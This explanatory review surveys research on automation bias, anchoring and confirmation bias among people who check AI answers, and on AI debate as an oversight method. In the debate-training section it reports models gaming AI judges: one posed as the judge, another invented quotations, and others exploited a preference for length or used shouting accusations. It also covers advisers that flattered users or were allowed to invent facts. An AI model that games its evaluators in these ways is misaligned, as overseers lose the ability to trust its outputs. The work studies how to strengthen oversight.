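Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias, since a person who accepts the machine's answer too readily may then interpret everything else to fit it.

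Justified deference means relying on a system because it is more likely to be right than you are. Suppose a system is right on 75% of two-choice questions, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the subject is right on 50%. The evaluator does best by accepting every answer, even though 25% of them are wrong. Counting the wrong answers an evaluator accepts therefore can't show whether the evaluator is biased.

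A better sign is how evaluators' confidence changes after they check an answer. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An evaluator who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right should rise to 82% after finding no contradiction and drop to 43% after finding one. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 66%. The figures depend on the example, but evaluators who know how reliable their research is should never gain confidence in wrong answers on average.

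### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people did gain confidence in wrong answers. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each of them 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. For each question, participants went through five steps:

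1. They estimated how likely each option was to be right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that such answers were right most of the time but not always.
3. They revised their estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
5. They gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one example from a longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by a single word. GPT-4 answered that one version meant crying and the other screaming, and its top research suggestion was to look up the two Lojban words.

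Participants who didn't see the suggestions ended up with 74% of answers right, and those who did got 73%. Each person had spent up to 16 hours on research and done no better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose when they read it and rose again after the research. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart.

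The participants' written explanations suggest why. Several treated their failure to find contrary evidence as proof that the AI's answer was right, although they were searching in fields they barely understood. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". That sounds more like deference than confirmation bias, though both probably contributed.

The research suggestions may have failed because they weren't very good. Experts judged that only 39% of those written for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Among the first 67 participants, the suggestions seemed to do slight harm (72% correct, compared with 74% without them). This difference disappeared among the other 39, who received revised instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer, but they still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

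Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also got 73% right on average, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answers raised the weakest researchers' scores and lowered the best researchers' scores. If so, it would also have made people's mistakes more alike, and so harder for a majority vote to correct. It is hard to be sure, because this group had only ten people and they were not randomly assigned to it. Without a proper comparison group, the experiment also can't show how much of the rise in confidence came from seeing the answer first.

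### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI system. Participants did substantially better than the system alone and better than they did without it. One explanation is that they cross-examined the system and found its weak points.

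When Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that people who answered a factual exam question correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the system on the others. But harder questions might have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. The pattern was also absent from the other task, which involved long stories that participants didn't have time to read, so their explanation accounts for the original success on only one of the two tasks.

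If people overrule an AI system only when they think they know the answer, the benefit of their judgment will shrink as systems improve. Suppose people think they know the answer to 30% of questions and are right on 95% of those. If the system is right on only 70% of the same questions, overruling it raises overall accuracy by 7.5 percentage points (0.3 × 25). If a better system is right on 98% of them, overruling it lowers overall accuracy by 0.9 points. On the remaining questions, people accept the system's answer, so they never catch its errors.

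The benefits of real cross-examination may not last either, because a more consistent system would give people fewer contradictions to catch. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people chat with GPT-3.5 about similar questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people using it were right 71% of the time. In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer to a question the model had got wrong beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its answers, pieced together information from them, or both.

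Hiding the system's answer may not be enough to prevent these problems, since evaluators can often guess it. Someone deciding whether an AI system is safe probably knows that the system would describe itself as safe and that its developer hopes it is safe.

### Trust with and without feedback

In everyday life, people use the same assistant many times, so they might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually an AI system told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to invent facts. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On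 the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question in the first three experiments.

| Participants' first answer | Told the right answers? | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
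| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they trusted the accurate assistant far more than the inaccurate one, but without it, a perfect record and a very poor one had about the same effect (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance).

In the bottom two rows, however, the assistant was always wrong on the fifth question. The 67% is therefore the share of people who were about 95% sure of a correct answer but gave it up because the assistant, which had been right until then, disagreed. Many of them had good reason to give it up, since the assistant had disagreed with them on two of the first four questions and the feedback had shown that they were wrong both times. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Although feedback protects people from a system that is always bad, it makes them more vulnerable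 to one that is reliable until an important question.

The 61% in the top row is harder to justify, because these people had just seen the assistant get four out of four questions wrong. On a two-choice question, that record is a reason to pick the option the assistant didn't choose. About 40% of them might have switched anyway because they were so unsure of their first answers, but that still leaves many who followed an assistant they had good reason to distrust. Afterwards, they rated it as unreliable, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

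People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them on the first four questions, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet rejecting an answer didn't make them warier of the AI. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

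### Human advisers, flattery and truth

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for whichever answer they were assigned. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a person. This gap appeared on the first question, before either kind of adviser had a track record. Everyone received feedback, and GPT-5's success rate on the last question was 90% when its record was perfect, compared with 55% when it was mixed. Human advisers' success rate rose only from 45% with a mixed record to 51% with a perfect one, which could have been chance. Jones and colleagues think that people who argued for the right answer may have explained it too badly to get credit for it. The human advisers were untrained, and an expert might have done better.

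In the third experiment, most of the AI's influence came from what it wrote, not from its being an AI. Participants who saw only a one-line message with the AI's answer and no reasons adopted that answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation with it.

Flattery may have been part of that. When the AI flattered participants in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how they had opened the conversation. But the flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so the AI may just have flattered people who were already easier to persuade. And GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

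True answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people began with a firm view. Jones and colleagues estimate that AI systems persuaded people who were 50% confident in their first answer about equally often with true and false answers. Among people who were 90% confident, true answers did better by about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade to change their minds. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and they presumably ask AI systems mostly about things they are unsure of.

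### People who correct AI-suggested labels

Much human checking now consists of reviewing labels that an AI system has already filled in. These labels are then used to train or test other systems.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in quotes from community discussions, many of them about COVID vaccination in New York. When annotators worked alone, a majority of the five people who read a New York quote chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they could see the suggestions, the majority chose 81 to 87% of them. All five agreed with 8% of the suggestions when they worked alone and with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster.

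These themes are a matter of interpretation, so some of the changes may have been improvements. In another labelling project, *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which shows annotators the AI's labels only after they have made their own first judgement, the AI caught several labels that people had missed. But labels that a model has influenced can't fairly measure the same model. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against the assisted labels instead of the independent ones, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although the model itself had not changed. A similar problem arises when people correct an AI judge's scores and developers feed the corrections back to it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people's tendency to agree with the judge then contaminates the data meant to improve it.

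For tasks with a right answer, the best evidence comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people were asked to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they could count both undercorrection (accepting a wrong figure) and overcorrection (rejecting a right one). People caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions.

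People also rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, when they had to type in the correct figure after each rejection, so accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that a system's track record has little effect without feedback.

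People who liked AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. That advantage depends on how many errors there are to find. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so people who tended to doubt the figures were more likely to be right. If only one in a hundred had been wrong, the sceptics would have lost more accuracy by rejecting correct figures than they gained by catching errors.

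### Would experts, newer models or open questions change the picture?

Most of these participants were not experts, and expertise seems to help, though not reliably. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The same article cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice did significant harm whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a response to advice of any kind.

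Pathologists resisted AI advice better than the radiologists did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed their answer in only 67 of 560 assessments. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these and introduced one in 38, or 7% of all assessments. This 7% can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include the many in which the AI's advice was right.

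People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public both rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Training people to be more suspicious could make that problem worse.

The experiments by Recchia and colleagues used AI systems from 2023. Today's systems are right much more often, which makes deferring to them more sensible and checking them harder. Suppose a reviewer objects to 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the system is right 75% of the time, 82% of the objections are sound. If it is right 99% of the time, only 12% are, even though the reviewer is just as skilled. A reviewer who stops objecting as a result will miss the errors that remain.

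Both Recchia and colleagues and Jones and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, so an evaluator who found a flaw in the AI's answer knew which answer to give instead. But a reviewer who finds a flaw in a safety report still has to work out what is true, and may be tempted to keep the report's conclusion for lack of a better one.

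## Does hearing the opposing side protect the evaluator?

People judge more accurately after hearing both sides than after hearing one adviser who is as likely to be wrong as right. But presentation still sways people who hear both sides, and AI systems trained to win debates have learned to exploit the AI models that judge those debates.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. Their premise was that defending a lie is harder than refuting one, because a liar has to keep a whole false account consistent, while the opponent only has to find one flaw and show it to the judge.

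Debate could also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose an AI system supports a claim with an argument in 10 parts, each with 10 sections of 10 steps. Nobody has time to check all 1,000 steps. In a debate, the opponent picks the part it thinks is wrong, then a section of that part, then a single step, and the judge checks only that step. If the claim is false, at least one step must be wrong, and a capable opponent can lead the judge to it.

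This works only if the judge gets the last step right. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of steps, in ways that a debater can predict. A sound argument with 1,000 steps would then contain about 10 true steps that the judge would reject, and a dishonest opponent needs only one. If the judge's errors fall at random, the chance that the argument contains no such step is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

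Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win this way. Irving and Amanda Askell had already warned in 2019 that debate depends on how people actually judge arguments, and that AI safety therefore needs social scientists. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, both UK AISI's sketch of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point.

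A dishonest debater can also build an argument so tangled that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Theorists have made more progress on this problem. One earlier protocol guaranteed that training would make debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy on every question. A debater with a correct claim can always win by breaking it down correctly, and an honest opponent almost always defeats an incorrect claim. But proofs like these generally rely on the judge's answers to the simplest questions, so they don't protect the judge if those answers are wrong.

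### Two advisers or one

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Judges could question the AI in both kinds of session. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each kind.

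| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over the single adviser was much larger among mainstream judges than among sceptics because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate. Among sceptics, debate's lead was 4.7 points, which could have been due to chance.

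Whether debate works better than a single adviser depends on how often the adviser argues for a falsehood. Rahman and colleagues give figures for different cases, which combine to show that judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. With debate, they were right 70% of the time. Debate therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points compared with an adviser arguing for the truth, and raised it by 33 points compared with one arguing for a falsehood. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would do better than debate, so debate makes most sense for an AI system that nobody has good reason to trust.

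Carro and colleagues used less controversial topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is good evidence that the debates corrected mistakes, but weaker evidence that debate beats a single adviser. The debate group started 10 points lower, and below what guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. With only about 80 or 90 people in each group, the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. The team also tested whether a debate helps people judge a related claim that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for the discussed claims, but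 not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

### Giving one side a persuasive style

Neither of these experiments gave one side a rhetorical advantage. In their detective debates, Liu and colleagues gave one side a persuasive style, which moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average. Participants read six speeches, in which each side told the story, accused its suspect and rebutted the other side's case, but they never saw the original story.

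The experiment's totals give no sign that the styles helped truth more than falsehood. Participants accused the right suspect about 51% of the time in the plain debates, 60% when the true side used a style, and 43% when the false side did. Using a style therefore gained either side 8 or 9 percentage points. These estimates are rough, since only 72 people judged the plain debates and each gain could be wrong by more than 10 points.

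The 51% is also a poor result for debate itself, since random guessing would have been right half the time. The team had made the task hard by using the innocent character whom earlier readers had found most suspicious as the false suspect in each story. No group judged the cases without a debate, so the debates may have helped people who would otherwise have done worse.

One of the stories shows how an argument can draw attention away from the best evidence. The thief's pointed heels had left marks in a bedroom carpet, but the other side could point out that a colonel's baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the stolen necklace. Of the 34 participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict, 29 accused the right person. Only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons did, and many of those 16 had focused on the pockets.

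Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but each story kept the same speaking order in every version. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% in the second pair. The second pair may simply have been harder. Running every story in both orders would test this.

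The team had screened the styled debates with AI judges, so the 8.6-point effect is probably larger than ordinary jargon or padding would produce. But the screening also makes the test more realistic, because training an AI system to win debates would select for persuasive arguments far more strictly.

The other feature may have made the styles look more powerful than they are. When the team gave one side a style, it left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't object to the style. An opponent who saw a false dilemma would presumably point it out, and the case for debate relies on opponents doing that. The experiment shows that hearing an opposing case isn't enough to protect people from these styles, but it didn't test opponents who object to them.

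A judge's confidence may not be a good guide to accuracy either. In the detective debates, the most confident participants were right less than half of the time. Confidence was a better guide in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where neither side had a special style. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

### How debate can help on average and still be exploitable

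These results don't contradict each other. Suppose the true side wins 58% of verdicts in plain debates, as Carro and colleagues found, and a persuasive style adds 9 points for whichever side uses it, as Liu and colleagues found. If only the false side uses the style, the judge's accuracy falls to 49%, no better than guessing. If both sides use it and the effects cancel out, accuracy returns to 58%. The figures come from different tasks, so the calculation is only illustrative.

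The same figures suggest that training would tend to produce a debater that argues for the truth in a manipulative way. A debater free to choose its answer would raise its chance of winning by 16 points (from 42% to 58%) if it switched from the false answer to the true one, and by another 9 if it added the manipulative style. Manipulative arguments for the truth might be tolerable as long as the debater can work out the true answer. But when it can't, or when it has to defend a false one, it can improve only its style.

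An average can also hide questions on which judges do badly, and debaters who argue to win can steer a dispute towards those questions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their results describe average cases. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that what matters is how judges do in the worst case a debater could lead them into.

Allowing a reply therefore protects judges less than it seems to. Similarly, hearing competing political frames reduces framing effects but does not eliminate them.

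### Training with an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested training by debate. They trained a model to solve competition maths problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model does the job of the human raters.) In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

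Without a critic, the judge's approval of the solutions kept rising while their accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to do this. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then stayed near the peak. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. The stability matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer who had no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

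But in early runs with no limit on length, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved this, although they may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limits, the critic wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", whether it was instructed to be an honest broker or to make the strongest case against the solution.

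Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't very troubled by a dishonest critic, because they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Their view makes sense if the aim is to train a careful solver, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads a debate to make a decision, because that person also reads the critic's false objections.

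Another of the team's experiments casts some doubt on the idea that truth is easier to argue for. They used the right answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. A critic trained only to say whether solutions were correct learned to do so accurately. So the model could learn to recognise the truth but had trouble convincing the judge of it.

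More debate helped when the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level debate had achieved with the stronger judge. But the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations, so the improvement didn't come from a more honest exchange.

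It isn't clear that debate works in these experiments for the reason its inventors gave. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares debate with a single adviser on a task in which AI agents help a judge classify images. As the agents grew more capable, a judge that had stopped learning did worse with a single adviser but not with debate. However, debate was barely better than combining the judge's verdicts on random parts of each image. An opponent may therefore help mainly by making the judge harder to exploit, and do little to reveal the truth. When the judge kept learning, debate had no clear advantage over a single adviser.

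A critic is also of little use to a judge who doesn't check the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger AI debaters and weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. Unlike the advisers in the human experiments, the debaters never had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen. Debate improved the verdicts in three pairs, mostly because the share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a person who can't follow either side's argument is in much the same position as the judges in those two pairs.

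All these training experiments used AI judges, and most used problems with answers that a program can check. On open questions, a critic's bluffs would be harder to expose. Human judges also have different weaknesses from AI judges. A word limit stops a critic from exploiting a judge's preference for longer arguments, but someone would have to find and block each of the other weaknesses too.

### Would a jury be harder to fool?

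If every judge has blind spots, a group of judges with different blind spots might do better, so Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics of jury decisions to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 analysed how the reliability of a group's decision depends on its size. But adding judges doesn't correct a bias they all share, so a jury needs judges with different biases.

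Suppose each trick a debater tries has a 10% chance of working on any given judge. With one judge, or with several who all fall for the same tricks, the debater finds a trick that works after about 10 attempts on average. With three judges who respond independently, it needs a trick that works on at least two of them. Only 2.8% of tricks do, so it needs about 36 attempts. With seven judges it needs about 370. A careful human advocate would probably give up long before that, but an AI system in training can easily make thousands of attempts. A diverse jury therefore makes judge hacking harder but doesn't rule it out.

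In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, accuracy was highest when they combined people's verdicts into juries and gave more weight to confident ones. It rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Most of this improvement came from the debate, because individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Equal voting added only about 1 point to that, and weighting by confidence added about 4. If errors had been independent, a majority of three such judges would have been right about 67% of the time. The team formed these juries by regrouping verdicts they had already collected.

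Discussion didn't improve people's verdicts. Groups of two to four people were right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate and 62.2% after talking it over. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

Diversity seemed to matter more among AI judges. In panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be chance. The copies tended to give in to the majority, more often when they were right. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority gave up 26% of their correct answers and 18% of their wrong ones. In the diverse panels, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. The diverse judges differed in both their underlying model and the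 personal background they had been told to adopt, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

None of these debaters was trying to fool a jury, so the experiments tested whether groups correct ordinary mistakes. They do not show whether a diverse group can resist a debater that has trained against it.

If a debater might have such a trick, unanimous agreement can be a warning sign. *When consensus acquits* examines this idea through the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court where, according to tradition, a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. In standard jury models, judges reach their views independently, so each extra vote for one side makes that side more likely to be right. This no longer holds if something could have swayed all the judges at once.

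Suppose nine reviewers judge a debate about whether an AI system is safe, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer normally picks the right side 70% of the time. There is also a 5% chance, whether or not the system is safe, that the side calling it safe uses a trick that persuades all nine. If seven of the nine vote "safe", the trick wasn't used, and the system has about a 99% chance of being safe. If all nine vote "safe", the chance is only about 64%.

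## What makes evaluators harder to mislead?

Changing how evaluators work probably protects them better than warning them about biases, and expertise protects them less than most people expect. Researchers have tested most of the known safeguards only in settings where nobody was trying to get around them.

### Does expertise help?

Legal training teaches people to ignore irrelevant information, so lawyers and judges are a good test of whether expertise protects against anchors. In the best-known experiment, from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), junior lawyers each rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand, then sentenced a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that the demand was always three or nine months. Lawyers who rolled the higher number gave longer sentences, even though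 79% of participants said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

Some later accounts mistakenly describe these lawyers as judges. Another experiment in the same paper did test practising judges and prosecutors, who had 13 years' experience on average. They were told that the prosecutor's demand was a random number, but it still influenced them. Englich (2006) reports in *Blind or Biased?* that experienced judges in this research were as biased as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their sentences.

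Both experiments were small, with 52 and 39 participants. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The difference between high and low anchors had an effect size of *d* = 0.91, or 0.62 after a correction for publication bias. Before that correction, it was 0.84 among professionals and 0.94 among laypeople. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the effect size was 0.49 among professionals and 0.64 among laypeople. Legal expertise might therefore reduce anchoring by 10 to 25%, but both differences between the groups could be due to chance.

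Judges also respond to numbers that they have good reason to disregard. In an experiment described in Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie's *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), federal magistrate judges awarded an injured plaintiff an average of $1,249,000. Other judges first had to rule on a baseless motion claiming that the case was worth less than the $75,000 needed to bring it in federal court. Nearly all rejected the motion, but they awarded an average of only $882,000. In another experiment, administrative law judges awarded a median of $6,250 to a woman whose supervisor had racially abused and then fired her. When she mentioned that a similar plaintiff on a television court show had received $415,300, the median rose to $50,000.

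These anchors were sums of money, but Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026) report in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* that even a street address influenced the judgements of 563 judges. This is surprising because the supposed effect of incidental numbers has mostly failed to replicate elsewhere.

Knowing the law doesn't help judges much in deciding how much money to award for a lost arm. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie asked 242 judges in Ohio to set compensation for a teacher who had lost an arm. To provide some of the missing knowledge, they told half of the judges about three awards that appeal courts had upheld: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1,050,000 for an amputated leg and crippling back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with severe brain damage. The anchor was again an award from a television show. The table gives the judges' median awards.

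| | Anchor of $150,000 | No anchor | Anchor of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| With examples | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The examples removed the high anchor's effect on the median award, but not the low anchor's. They also raised awards by $250,000 among judges who saw the low anchor or no anchor, presumably because the examples acted as anchors themselves. A second analysis found no reliable effect of the high anchor even without the examples, so there may have been less bias for the examples to correct than the medians suggest.

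Someone reviewing an AI system would probably benefit in the same way from knowing how often comparable systems fail. But whoever picks those systems can influence the reviewer's estimate, so the developer shouldn't pick them.

### Warnings, rewards and training

Telling people about a bias does little by itself. Englich cites a 1996 study in which a warning did not reduce anchoring, and Weber and Röseler's participants were still anchored after reading an explanation of the effect. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, participants who said they were familiar with the bias in question chose the side exploiting it just as often as other participants did (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). One reason may be that people who know an anchor has influenced them still don't know by how much.

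Paying for accuracy has also done little, in the anchoring metastudy and among the people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues. Making evaluators justify their judgments doesn't seem to help either. Rachlinski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which judges who had to explain their awards were as susceptible to an irrelevant anchor as judges who didn't.

Training works better, especially if it includes practice. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) tested people who either played a computer game or watched a video about several biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. The games, which gave players personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

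Participants in a bias-training study know that the tests are about bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore trained 290 graduate students and measured the result with a class exercise that didn't mention bias, a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students who trained before the exercise were 29% less likely than those who trained afterwards to choose an inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Who trained first depended on the course timetable, so the two groups might have differed in other ways.

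A 2021 review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found few studies of whether the effects of training to reduce cognitive biases last, and hardly any of whether they transfer to new situations. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that the training improves decisions in real life. Even training that transfers covers only the biases it teaches, and a persuader could exploit a different one.

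A quicker technique, which psychologists call "considering the opposite", is to have evaluators list reasons why a claim might be wrong before they judge it. In a 2000 study by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, car experts who did this were less influenced by an anchor when they valued a used car. It takes only a few minutes, but the evaluator has to know enough to think of good objections. An evaluator who can't think of any may conclude that the claim is sound, much as Recchia and colleagues' participants became surer of wrong answers when their research turned up no contradiction.

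Recognising a persuasive style may offer some protection. Of the 297 people who read a detective debate in which one side used such a style, 88 correctly named that side. Of those 88, 48% had chosen that side in their verdict, compared with 63% of the others. But participants named the biased side only after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Many participants also reported biased debating when neither side used such a style (49%, compared with 55% when one side did).

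People who correctly identified which side used the style were no more accurate about the crime (52% against 51%). That isn't surprising, because the true side used a style as often as the false side did, so rejecting the style eliminated about as many right verdicts as wrong ones. Suspicion helps when dishonest speakers use the style more. If the false side used it in 80% of debates and the true side in the rest, people who chose the styled side 63% of the time would be right in 42% of cases, and people who chose it 48% of the time would be right in 51%.

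### Changing the procedure

Procedural safeguards keep the trigger for a bias away from evaluators, or balance its effects, so evaluators don't have to notice it.

Evaluators can guard against anchors and automation bias by recording their own estimate before they see anyone else's. The timing matters because annotators in the study by Schroeder and colleagues chose GPT-4's labels far more often when they could see them. But Recchia and colleagues' experiment showed that an early estimate doesn't protect the final one. It is more useful as a record. If a reviewer's estimate of a risk falls from 12% to 3% after they read a report, a colleague can ask what evidence justified the change. This safeguard takes an extra round of work and adds little if the evaluators know nothing about the subject.

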